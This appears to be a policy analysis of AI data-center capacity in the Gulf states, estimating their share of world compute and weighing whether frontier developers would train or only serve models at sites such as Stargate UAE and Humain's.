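Most forecasts for the Gulf are in gigawatts, so calculating its share requires a world total in gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the basis for a scenario about Europe's future with AI, estimates that the world had about 30 GW of AI data centers at the start of 2026 and will have about 370 GW by 2031. It forecasts that growth will slow from 2.2x a year now to 1.25x a year by 2031, mainly because the machines that print the most advanced chips are in short supply.

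Humain's percentages don't fit its own building plans. It aims for 7% of the world's AI training and inference by 2030, when it plans to have 1.9 GW of data centers:

1.9 GW ÷ 7% ≈ 27 GW

Humain's target of 1.9 GW would be 7% of the world's capacity in 2030 only if the world had 27 GW, less than it had at the start of 2026. The target is 0.5% of 370 GW, and 7% would be about 26 GW. Humain also aims to have 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, but its 6.6 GW would be 6% of only 110 GW, which the world will probably pass around the end of 2027. Humain may have used an old forecast of world capacity or a narrower definition of "AI training and inference", but no plausible definition explains a difference of almost fourteen times.

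SemiAnalysis was more cautious about shares and more optimistic about construction. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), published in May 2025, before the war with Iran, forecast more than 6 GW of working data centers in the region by 2030, with "significant upside risk". Six gigawatts would be 1.6% of 370 GW if all of it were for AI, but the forecast covers data centers in general. The article also predicted that G42 would order hundreds of thousands of GPUs for 2026. G42's announced export approval stayed at 35,000 until July 2026, so any larger orders must have been for later delivery or for its sites abroad.

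Adding up announced targets gives a higher estimate. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* puts the combined targets of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE at 8–10 GW. That would be 2.2–2.7% of the world's capacity in 2031 if all of it were built by then, which nobody has promised.

The highest forecast from an independent analyst is in *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025), which estimates that the six Gulf monarchies could account for 5–10% of new AI GPUs over the next decade. Soliman attributes this to their cheap energy, abundant capital, political commitment and chip agreements with Washington. The forecast covers only new GPUs, but a share of additions soon converges with the share of the total when the total more than doubles every year.

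Soliman's forecast looks difficult to meet in the near term. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the world would add about 67 million H100-equivalents of running chips in 2027. A 5% to 10% share would be 3.3 million to 6.7 million, so the Gulf would have to open the equivalent of one and a half to three and a half complete Stargate UAEs that year. But the forecast covers a whole decade, and most of the decade's chips will come near its end, so it could still come true if the Gulf builds very quickly in the 2030s.

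Europe 2031 gives about 11% of world AI compute around 2030 to all countries outside the United States, China and Europe, with no separate share for the Gulf. It cites gigawatt-scale projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The Gulf projects it lists add up to 8.5 GW, a little over a third of the 24 GW in those six countries. If the Gulf got the same fraction of the 11%, it would have about 4% of the world total. If it built the 8.5 GW and nothing else, it would have 2.3%. For the Gulf to reach 10%, the other four countries, Japan, Australia, Malaysia and the rest of Asia, Africa and Latin America would together have to have only 1%.

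Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) also treats 10% as a ceiling. Even leaving the war aside, it doubts that the Gulf would ever host more than that, because the region has only about 2% of the world's economic output, a small workforce and modest electricity production. It also cites Amelia Michael of GovAI, an AI policy research group, who observes that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States.

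Foreign companies can pay for data centers that the local economy doesn't need, so the size of an economy doesn't strictly limit its computing capacity. Patel and colleagues expect foreign companies to do this in the Gulf, because American grids are running out of spare capacity and Gulf investors accept lower returns. Epoch AI says AI companies may be planning the same projects partly to stay on good terms with Gulf investors. If that is the main motive, a company needs a respectable project in the region, but it doesn't have to be the company's largest.

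| Source | Figure | What it covers | Equivalent share of world AI capacity around 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain | 7% by 2030 | One company | 0.5%, from its 1.9 GW target |
| Humain | 6% by 2034 | One company | Less than 2%, even if it had 6.6 GW by 2030 |
| Patel and colleagues | More than 6 GW by 2030 | All working data centers in the Middle East | About 1.6%, if all were for AI |
| CSIS | 8–10 GW, no date | Targets of three Gulf states | 2.2–2.7%, if all were built |
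| Europe 2031 | About 11% around 2030 | All countries outside the US, China and Europe | 2.3–4% for the Gulf |
| Soliman | 5–10% over a decade | New GPUs in six Gulf states | 5–10%, if reached by 2030 |
| Epoch AI | At most about 10% | AI data centers in the Gulf | A ceiling, not a forecast |

A country's share of world AI capacity can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured in gigawatts or computing power. Europe 2031 notes that China has about 11% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips need more electricity for the same work. The difference favors the Gulf for now, since nearly all its chips will be new Nvidia models. At the end of 2026, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be 0.3% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but 0.5–0.6% of its running compute.

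### Low, middle and high cases for January 2028

A forecast for the whole Gulf has to allow for projects that finish late or are only partly built. The next table lists the projects that could have working chips by January 2028, their computing power if complete, and the fraction assumed to be running by then in each of three cases. In the low case, war or a lack of money stops almost everything that isn't already built or on order. In the middle case, work continues at roughly its present pace. In the high case, nearly every project meets its announced dates.

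| Project | H100-equivalents if complete | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stargate UAE, other 800 MW | 1,768,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Microsoft, chips licensed by 2025 | 26,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Microsoft, 200 MW with Khazna | 200,000 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Humain's 84 MW Nvidia order | 150,000 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
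| Humain's 250 MW with AMD and Cisco | 550,000 | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| Amazon's 50 MW in Riyadh | 64,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Nebius's 50 MW at Oxagon | 110,000 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| **Total running** | | **400,000** | **640,000** | **2,800,000** |
| **Share of 108 million worldwide** | | **0.4%** | **0.6%** | **2.6%** |

The world total of 108 million is the 16 million running at the end of 2025, multiplied by 2.6 for each of two years of growth. If the world's compute triples each year instead, the three shares fall to 0.3%, 0.4% and 1.9%. The AMD and Nebius rows use the 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for the later Abu Dhabi buildings.

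The delivery rates are judgments, and the most important is the rate for the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE. That capacity accounts for about four-fifths of the difference between the middle and high cases. The middle case counts none of it because, at the pace of the first two buildings, the next ones won't be ready in time. Opening even 200 MW of newer chips early would add about 440,000 H100-equivalents and raise the middle case to 1%.

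The table leaves out xAI's 500 MW Saudi data center, which is very unlikely to open before mid-2028, and Qualcomm's 200 MW for Humain, whose status is unclear.

For the end of 2030 the calculation has to be in gigawatts, because nobody knows how fast the chips of that year will be.

| Project | Planned capacity (GW) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1.0 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
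| Rest of the UAE–US AI Campus | 4.0 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Humain's 2030 target | 1.9 | 15% | 40% | 100% |
| xAI in Saudi Arabia | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Microsoft and Amazon | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Total running (GW)** | | **0.9** | **2.4** | **5.7** |
| **Share of 370 GW worldwide** | | **0.3%** | **0.7%** | **1.5%** |

Humain's 40% in the middle case is close to what its known funding could build, not counting chips. The UAE part of the low case, about 0.6 GW, is slightly more than Wood Mackenzie's electricity forecast allows. The high case is close to SemiAnalysis's 6 GW and may count some capacity twice, since xAI's data center could be part of Humain's target.

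The Gulf's capacity in 2030 is at least six times as large in the high case as in the low case, but it stays below 2% of the world's gigawatts in every case. If AI investment slumped and the world had only 150 GW, the Gulf's share would rise to 1.6% in the middle case and 3.8% in the high case. A slump that deep would probably hit Gulf projects too, because they rely on the same American tenants.

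### What a year's delay costs

A data center's share of world compute shrinks each year even if it loses no chips, because everyone else keeps adding more. A late project therefore opens with a smaller share than it would have had on time. For the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, with world compute growing 2.6 times a year:

- open in January 2028: 2.02 million ÷ 108 million ≈ 1.9%
- open in January 2029 with the same chips: 2.02 million ÷ 281 million ≈ 0.7%
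- open in January 2029 with newer chips in the last 800 MW: 2.48 million ÷ 281 million ≈ 0.9%

The last line assumes that chips do 26% more work per watt each year, the trend Epoch AI uses for sites several years away. Better chips make up for a little of the delay, but the project still loses more than half its share.

Delays will reduce the Gulf's share less in later years if growth in world AI capacity slows as Europe 2031 projects. If the Gulf's capacity stays fixed, its share falls by about 55% in a year when world capacity grows 2.2-fold, but by only 20% when it grows 1.25-fold. The months that Khazna and Humain lose in 2027 will therefore reduce the Gulf's share much more than an equal delay would in 2031.

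A data hall's share of world capacity may shrink even faster for inference. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power in general, because recent chips have much better memory and faster connections. Measured by capacity to run agents, a hall of GB300s starts with a larger share than it has when measured in H100-equivalents, but loses it sooner.

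### Location, ownership and use

All the shares so far are by location, so they include any chip inside the Gulf, whoever owns or uses it. Customs records, the best evidence of where chips are, suggest that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI, leaving 18% for the rest of the world.

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share is close to the 72% located in the United States only by coincidence. Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi count only toward the 71%, and G42's chips in Texas count only toward the 72%.

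The companies that use AI compute are often not the ones that own it, because most leading AI developers rent their chips (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025 but owned little of it.

| Capacity | Location | Owner of the chips | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | UAE | Probably G42 | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | UAE | Microsoft | Microsoft and its cloud customers |
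| Humain's Nvidia cloud | Saudi Arabia | Humain | Saudi ministries and companies |
| 50 MW of Humain's Nvidia order | Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | An American company |
| Amazon's AI Zone | Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon's cloud customers |
| Core42's sites in Texas and New York | United States | Probably G42 | Core42's cloud customers |

The last row shows that a Gulf company's compute can be outside the Gulf. In May 2025, G42's subsidiary Core42 had a 10 MW data center in Fort Worth and a 70 MW campus in upstate New York, according to Patel and colleagues. They thought the campus could pass 200 MW in 2026. If it did, G42 may now have as much capacity in New York as in the first two buildings of its Abu Dhabi campus.

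In the middle case for January 2028, the Gulf's share of world AI compute depends heavily on the measure. About 640,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.6% of the world total, would be in the Gulf. Excluding Microsoft's chips, and assuming Humain owns everything in its Nvidia order, Gulf companies would own about 0.5%. If G42 becomes an American company, as it reportedly plans to, that share would fall to 0.24%, although the chips would stay in the Gulf. Humain's own cloud and AMD systems, the part that a Gulf company would both own and operate for its customers, would make up about 0.15%.

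The first 200 MW would be a useful but small addition to OpenAI's computing capacity. The company was on course to roughly quadruple that capacity from 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2026, and the two Abu Dhabi buildings would supply about 4% of the new total.

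## Whether frontier developers would train models in the Gulf

xAI is the only frontier developer that has announced plans to train models in the Gulf, and its Saudi project still has no public site. Analysts disagree about whether others will follow.

In May 2025 Patel and colleagues described the Abu Dhabi campus as the region's future hub for both training and inference. Several American critics feared the same outcome. LCRS Politica's *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* warns that even if Washington sold chips only to American companies there, every AI developer would feel pressure to use cheap Gulf energy and capital. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* opposes giving the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia large shares of the world's compute, arguing that they aren't reliable allies.

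US officials have mostly talked about inference for the region. The US Department of Commerce said hyperscalers could use the campus for "regional compute with the ability to serve the Global South". Its announcement does not rule out training.

Peng Xiao of G42 wants the UAE to export AI services, and Tareq Amin's company, Humain, already sells inference to programmers abroad. The Middle East Institute sees an opportunity for American companies to sell computing from the Gulf to emerging markets.

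One site could do all of this, so the real disagreement is about how much of its time would go to each use.

### Whether the sites are big enough

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model in April 2026, at its site in Abilene, Texas, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Abilene site was then about as large as the first two Abu Dhabi buildings are now. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the site at about 100,000 Nvidia GB200s and a little over 200 MW in December 2025. A GB200 has about the same 8-bit speed as a GB300, so Abilene had roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 253,000 that the Abu Dhabi buildings should have.

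OpenAI may have added chips during the run, used other sites as well, or needed only part of Abilene. But the comparison is better evidence than the 100 MW run in Epoch AI's database, because it concerns a recent model from the company that will use the Abu Dhabi campus. Abilene also wasn't the largest site at the time, since New Carlisle had reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, according to Epoch AI.

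At its full gigawatt, Stargate UAE would be far larger than any site developers had in 2024 or 2025. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of what Stargate UAE should have when complete, but the sites it will have to compete with are much bigger.

| Date | Stargate UAE (H100-equivalents) | Largest site (H100-equivalents) | Stargate UAE as a share of the largest |
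|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 1,475,000 | 17% |
| January 2028, full 1 GW on Epoch AI's schedule | 2,020,000 | 3,700,000 | 55% |
| January 2029, full 1 GW a year late | 2,020,000–2,480,000 | about 8,000,000 | 25–31% |

The 8 million figure is an extrapolation that assumes the record keeps doubling about every ten and a half months in 2028, the rate Epoch AI's figures imply for November 2026 to January 2028.

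It is very uncertain how much of this capacity a frontier run will need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, estimates that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents if past trends continue. The complete Stargate UAE would be slightly too small for that. But developers divide their computing between many experiments, later stages of training and users, and the largest run on record in August 2026 was far smaller. A gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would probably be enough for a frontier run in 2028, but it wouldn't be the best place for the largest one, because an American developer would have bigger sites at home.

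### Whether the Gulf is faster or cheaper

The Carnegie paper contains the most detailed public model of where AI data centers make money. It estimates the lifetime value of the same 100 MW data center in ten countries, from construction costs, taxes, electricity, rental income and the time between project approval and first operation. The US version is worth about $10 billion over twelve years of operation plus a resale value. These changes would reduce that:

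| Change to the US data center | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |

Delay is expensive because a working 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, the two shortest times in the study. The UAE project is worth 3.5% more than the American one.

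Two months are worth about $120 million, or 1.2% of the total, at the rate for short delays. Speed therefore seems to explain only about a third of the UAE's lead, and lower taxes may explain much of the rest.

The estimate of 22 months looks about right so far. Khazna finished its first two Abu Dhabi buildings in roughly 18 months, and commissioning could well bring the total to 22. But the best American projects are faster. The first 147 MW at Abilene took 13 months.

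The 3.5% lead also leaves out the war with Iran. The paper tests two versions of it:

- **Short war:** a six-month delay, building costs up 10% and insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. The UAE falls 1.7% below the United States.
- **Long war:** a one-year delay, building costs up 20% and insurance at 1%. The UAE falls 7.8% below the United States, to sixth place.

The delays in Abu Dhabi have been closer to those in the short-war version, but insurance could cost much more than either version assumes. The paper cites an estimate that $100 million of war cover in the Gulf cost $5 million after the fighting began. If that was the price for a year, insuring the first two buildings and their chips for their full $7.6 billion would cost $380 million a year. The long-war version assumes a fifth of that rate.

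Even the UAE's prewar lead of 3.5% was small compared with the effect of demand. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by 8.5%. By the same ratio, the lead would disappear if tenants insisted on a discount of about 2% for putting their chips in the Gulf. A developer worried about losing a model or a site might easily want a larger discount.

The model doesn't distinguish between training and inference, because a rented chip earns the same either way. It is evidence that companies have good reasons to build in the UAE, but it provides little evidence about whether they would use the chips there for training or inference.

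Developers can often get Gulf money without training models in the Gulf, which weakens the financial case for training there. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) puts the assets managed by Gulf sovereign wealth funds at more than $5 trillion. The funds can spend this money anywhere. Abu Dhabi's MGX helped found the original Stargate in the United States, and the agreement for Stargate UAE included Emirati investment in American sites. However, an investor could make a local project a condition of funding.

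Electricity is different because a developer has to build where the power is. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that American grid and permitting problems are making the Gulf "increasingly indispensable" to the growth of AI. But by April 2026 OpenAI had secured more than 10 GW in the United States, a target it had set for 2029, including over 3 GW in 90 days. OpenAI wasn't short of American sites, although securing capacity is much easier than building it.

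This could change quickly, because legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed blocking new data centers and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. An extra year's delay would move the United States from second to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, while the UAE would stay first. The case for training in the Gulf therefore depends more on whether American politics delays data centers than on the price of Gulf electricity.

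The Gulf couldn't host the whole AI industry. Its six monarchies generated about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, less than a fifth of the US total.

### Existing contracts and unsettled law

Marks doubts that much training is left for the Gulf to win. He argues that American frontier developers have committed to getting most of their training compute through 2027 from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Broadcom, so only marginal runs could go elsewhere.

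This argument has two problems. First, the commitments are to suppliers, which can have sites in several countries. Microsoft, for example, already runs AI chips in the UAE and can import more without a license. Second, the full Stargate UAE probably won't open until after 2027, so Marks's point applies mainly to the first 200 MW and to Humain's early sites.

Developers also still rent large amounts of computing capacity at short notice. Anthropic did so at Colossus 1, although it already had long-term suppliers. A Gulf site might attract similar customers, but only once it has working chips.

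Marks's second argument is that if an American company trains a model in a Saudi data center, it isn't clear whose law governs the resulting weights, or whether the Saudi government could block an American demand for information about them. Saudi data-protection law covers personal data and wasn't written for model weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate.

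Contracts can settle some of these questions. Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts, according to Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*. In October 2025 Stargate UAE had no such agreement between companies, only the broader framework between the two governments. Humain's deals with Amazon and Nvidia had neither a company agreement of this kind nor a government framework. The legal objection is therefore much stronger in Saudi Arabia than in Abu Dhabi. A contract can't stop a government from passing a new law or seizing a building, though a government that did either would lose its other American tenants.

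Marks thinks legal uncertainty is part of the reason that training agreements in the Gulf are thin and inference contracts much larger. The deals signed since support his view. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI and G42 in November 2026. "Frontier" is an OpenAI product for running AI agents, so this is an inference contract. No new training agreement has appeared since xAI's.

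### Stolen weights and lost sites

A frontier model can cost billions of dollars to develop, but its weights fit into a few terabytes. A thief who copied them could run the model without having to develop it.

This is a real risk, but it applies to running models as well as training them, because anyone who runs a model in Abu Dhabi has to put its weights there. Microsoft was offering OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from the UAE in 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI began letting eligible businesses and public bodies keep their inference on chips inside the country, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. OpenAI has evidently decided it can protect at least some of its models there.

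Training a model in the Gulf would expose more than running one there. A training cluster holds a model that competitors haven't seen, often for months before release, along with the training code and some of the data. A company might accept the risk for a model it already sells but not for its next one.

Patel and colleagues propose defenses in four layers: cybersecurity, controls in the hardware, physical inspections and screening of staff. One of the hardware controls is a limit on how fast data can leave the site. For 2 terabytes of weights, the arithmetic is simple:

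- at 10 gigabits a second: about 27 minutes
- at 10 megabits a second: about 18 days

A slow connection gives guards time to notice someone stealing the weights. It works well for inference, since answers are mostly short pieces of text, but badly for pre-training, because the developer also needs to copy the weights out. For a model with a trillion parameters, each backup of the run might take up 14 terabytes. A 100-gigabit link could copy it to the United States in about 20 minutes, but a 10-megabit link would need more than four months.

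The developer therefore has to choose between protection against theft and protection against attack. If it made fast backups abroad, a missile strike on the campus would destroy the chips and delay the training run, but the developer would still have the model and could resume the run elsewhere if it had enough free chips. A separate, closely guarded channel for backups would help with both problems, but it would also be an obvious target for thieves.

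Abu Dhabi can also reduce the risk of attack. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials are considering air defenses that would intercept or jam drones and missiles. Brookings cautions that such measures are costly and may not work against large numbers of cheap drones.

### What splitting the campus would do

Spreading the UAE–US AI Campus over several sites, as planned, would affect training less than it might seem. The first gigawatt will apparently stay at one site. If officials divided the other 4 GW equally among eight sites, each would have 500 MW, more than twice Abilene's capacity in December 2025.

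A single pre-training run across several of those sites would need very fast links, because they would exchange results at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, with 2 bytes for each result and a step every 10 seconds:

1 trillion × 2 bytes ÷ 10 seconds = 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 terabits, a second

That is achievable with dedicated fiber inside a country the size of the UAE, where a signal makes a round trip between sites in a few milliseconds. Companies already do something similar over longer distances. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that both could be used for the same training jobs.

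The same traffic would be slow and expensive between Abu Dhabi and the United States. Researchers at Google DeepMind have developed methods that let each site train separately for many steps before the sites combine their results. If they did so every 500 steps, they would communicate about once every 83 minutes, and a 100-gigabit link could carry the 2 terabytes in under three minutes. Training separately for longer can make the resulting model slightly worse, and no developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model across continents this way.

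Spreading computing capacity across more sites would probably make frontier pre-training in the UAE more expensive, but would not prevent it. It might make some developers more willing to train there, since one strike could no longer destroy all the capacity.

### Whether distance favors regional inference

The official case for regional inference depends partly on latency, the delay between a request and the response. For every 1,000 km of distance, light takes at least 10 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fiber. Cables seldom follow the shortest route, and network equipment adds delay, so the estimates in the next table are double this minimum.

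| User in | Model in Abu Dhabi (ms) | Model in Frankfurt (ms) | Model in Virginia (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh | 15 | 85 | 220 |
| Mumbai | 40 | 130 | 260 |
| London | 110 | 15 | 120 |

For a user in Mumbai, moving the model from Virginia to Abu Dhabi saves about 0.22 seconds. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes 5 seconds to generate, so the total wait falls by about 4%. Moving the model from Frankfurt to Abu Dhabi cuts the wait by less than 2%. For a user in London, Abu Dhabi is hardly closer than Virginia and much farther than Frankfurt.

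The time saved matters even less for agents. Suppose an agent works for an hour and exchanges data with the user's computer 200 times. Running it in Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia would save a user in Mumbai 44 seconds, or about 1% of the hour. Many agents would take far longer than an hour.

Speech is the main exception today. People in conversation usually pause for about 0.2 seconds between turns, so an extra 0.22 seconds roughly doubles the pause. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that latency isn't a significant factor in most current uses, but they expect it to matter more for robots, self-driving cars and live translation. Brookings treats inference in general as sensitive to latency, but the figures above support that only for fast exchanges.

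Latency has little effect on inference, so the Gulf can serve distant customers almost as well as nearby ones. This strengthens the case for serving customers worldwide from the Gulf, but it weakens the claim that the region needs its own gigawatts, because a bank in Mumbai could use a model in Virginia with little inconvenience.

Rules that data must stay in the country are a better reason for a customer to want a nearby site. OpenAI offers local inference only in the UAE, the United States and Europe. But such rules create demand only for sites in the customer's own country. An Indian agency with a similar rule would need chips in India, so Abu Dhabi can't count on getting much of South Asia's most sensitive work.

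### Reinforcement learning as a middle case

A developer can use one site for both training and inference. In 2025 OpenAI said it was running early training and inference at Abilene at the same time.

Reinforcement learning is the most likely kind of frontier training for the Gulf, because the chips that generate a model's attempts can be far from those that update its weights. Suppose Abu Dhabi generated attempts for a site in Texas. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 1 byte each, the traffic would be modest:

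- **Into Abu Dhabi:** 1 terabyte of fresh weights, which takes 80 seconds on a 100-gigabit link
- **Out of Abu Dhabi:** 10 million tokens a second, at 10 bytes each, would use less than 1% of the same link

Limits on outgoing data, which protect against theft of the weights, are also workable because the weights only have to be sent in and what comes out is mostly text.

Prime Intellect, an American startup, demonstrated a version of this in May 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained using attempts from chips scattered around the world. The model was small by frontier standards, but a large company with its own fiber and identical chips at each site would have an easier job.

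The first two Abu Dhabi buildings should have spare chips. The Carnegie model assumes that a site sells 70% of its available computing time. If these buildings did the same, the unsold 30% would average about 76,000 H100-equivalents, close to the roughly 90,000 that a 100 MW training run would have used. Some of the spare time would come in pieces too short to be useful, and OpenAI would want to keep a reserve for sudden demand. But a company that has reserved chips by the year pays for them even when they are idle, so it has a good reason to use the spare time.

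Whether this counts as training depends on why someone is asking. Someone forecasting the Gulf's income could treat it as inference, because the chips do the same work as when they answer customers. But someone worried about security should treat it as model development, because the chips hold an unfinished frontier model. Brookings explicitly does so, listing inference for research among the activities that make a site sensitive.

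Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that AI's energy use has moved decisively from training to inference, and a McKinsey projection that inference will overtake training in 2027. It also cites a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute that found the trend unclear. A shift toward inference would favor the Gulf, whose contracts are already mostly for inference.

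A complete frontier pre-training run in the Gulf before 2029 seems unlikely. The first buildings are large enough for one, but OpenAI has several times as much capacity in Texas, with fewer legal and military risks. Some reinforcement learning in Abu Dhabi is much more likely and could begin soon after the chips are working. Pre-training in the Gulf would become more likely if American states blocked enough new sites, or if a Gulf government offered computing far below the market price.

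### What outsiders could see

The size of a data center doesn't show whether it will be used to train models or run them. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one that companies may use to experiment on, train or deploy models, and its satellite images can't show which of these a site is used for.

| Sign | Suggests training | Suggests inference | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and AMD chips fit either use | Groq or Qualcomm inference chips | Anyone who follows the orders |
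| Electricity use | Whole halls rise and fall together within seconds | Demand follows users' day | The site operator and the utility |
| Network | Terabit links between sites | Mostly ordinary internet connections | Cable suppliers and permit offices |
| Rental terms | One customer reserves thousands of chips for months | Many customers pay for use | The companies, or readers of their filings |
| Developer's statements | Names the site where it trained a model | Offers local processing | Everyone |

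Electricity use is probably the most informative technical sign that a data center is training models. In pre-training, thousands of chips calculate together and then wait together for results, so their power demand can swing sharply every few seconds. Demand from answering users is steadier because their requests arrive at different times. But operators often smooth the swings with batteries or software, and Abu Dhabi's utilities don't publish demand at individual data centers. Reinforcement learning would be harder to detect because chips generating attempts at tasks use power much like chips answering users.

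American officials should be able to learn more, at least in the UAE. G42 has promised them a system that monitors its clusters, and they could ask OpenAI directly. Chavez expects American officials to see less where a Gulf company runs the whole site, as Humain does with its Nvidia systems. Saudi officials have described those systems as a national asset for training the kingdom's own models, so some training there would not be surprising, and it would not be evidence of whether foreign developers would train there.

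If a frontier model is trained in the Gulf, the public will most likely find out from the developer. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, and G42 would have good reason to advertise a frontier model trained in Abu Dhabi. If the campus runs for two years without such an announcement, that will be fairly strong evidence against a full training run there. It will be much weaker evidence against reinforcement learning there, because developers rarely disclose where they generate their models' attempts.
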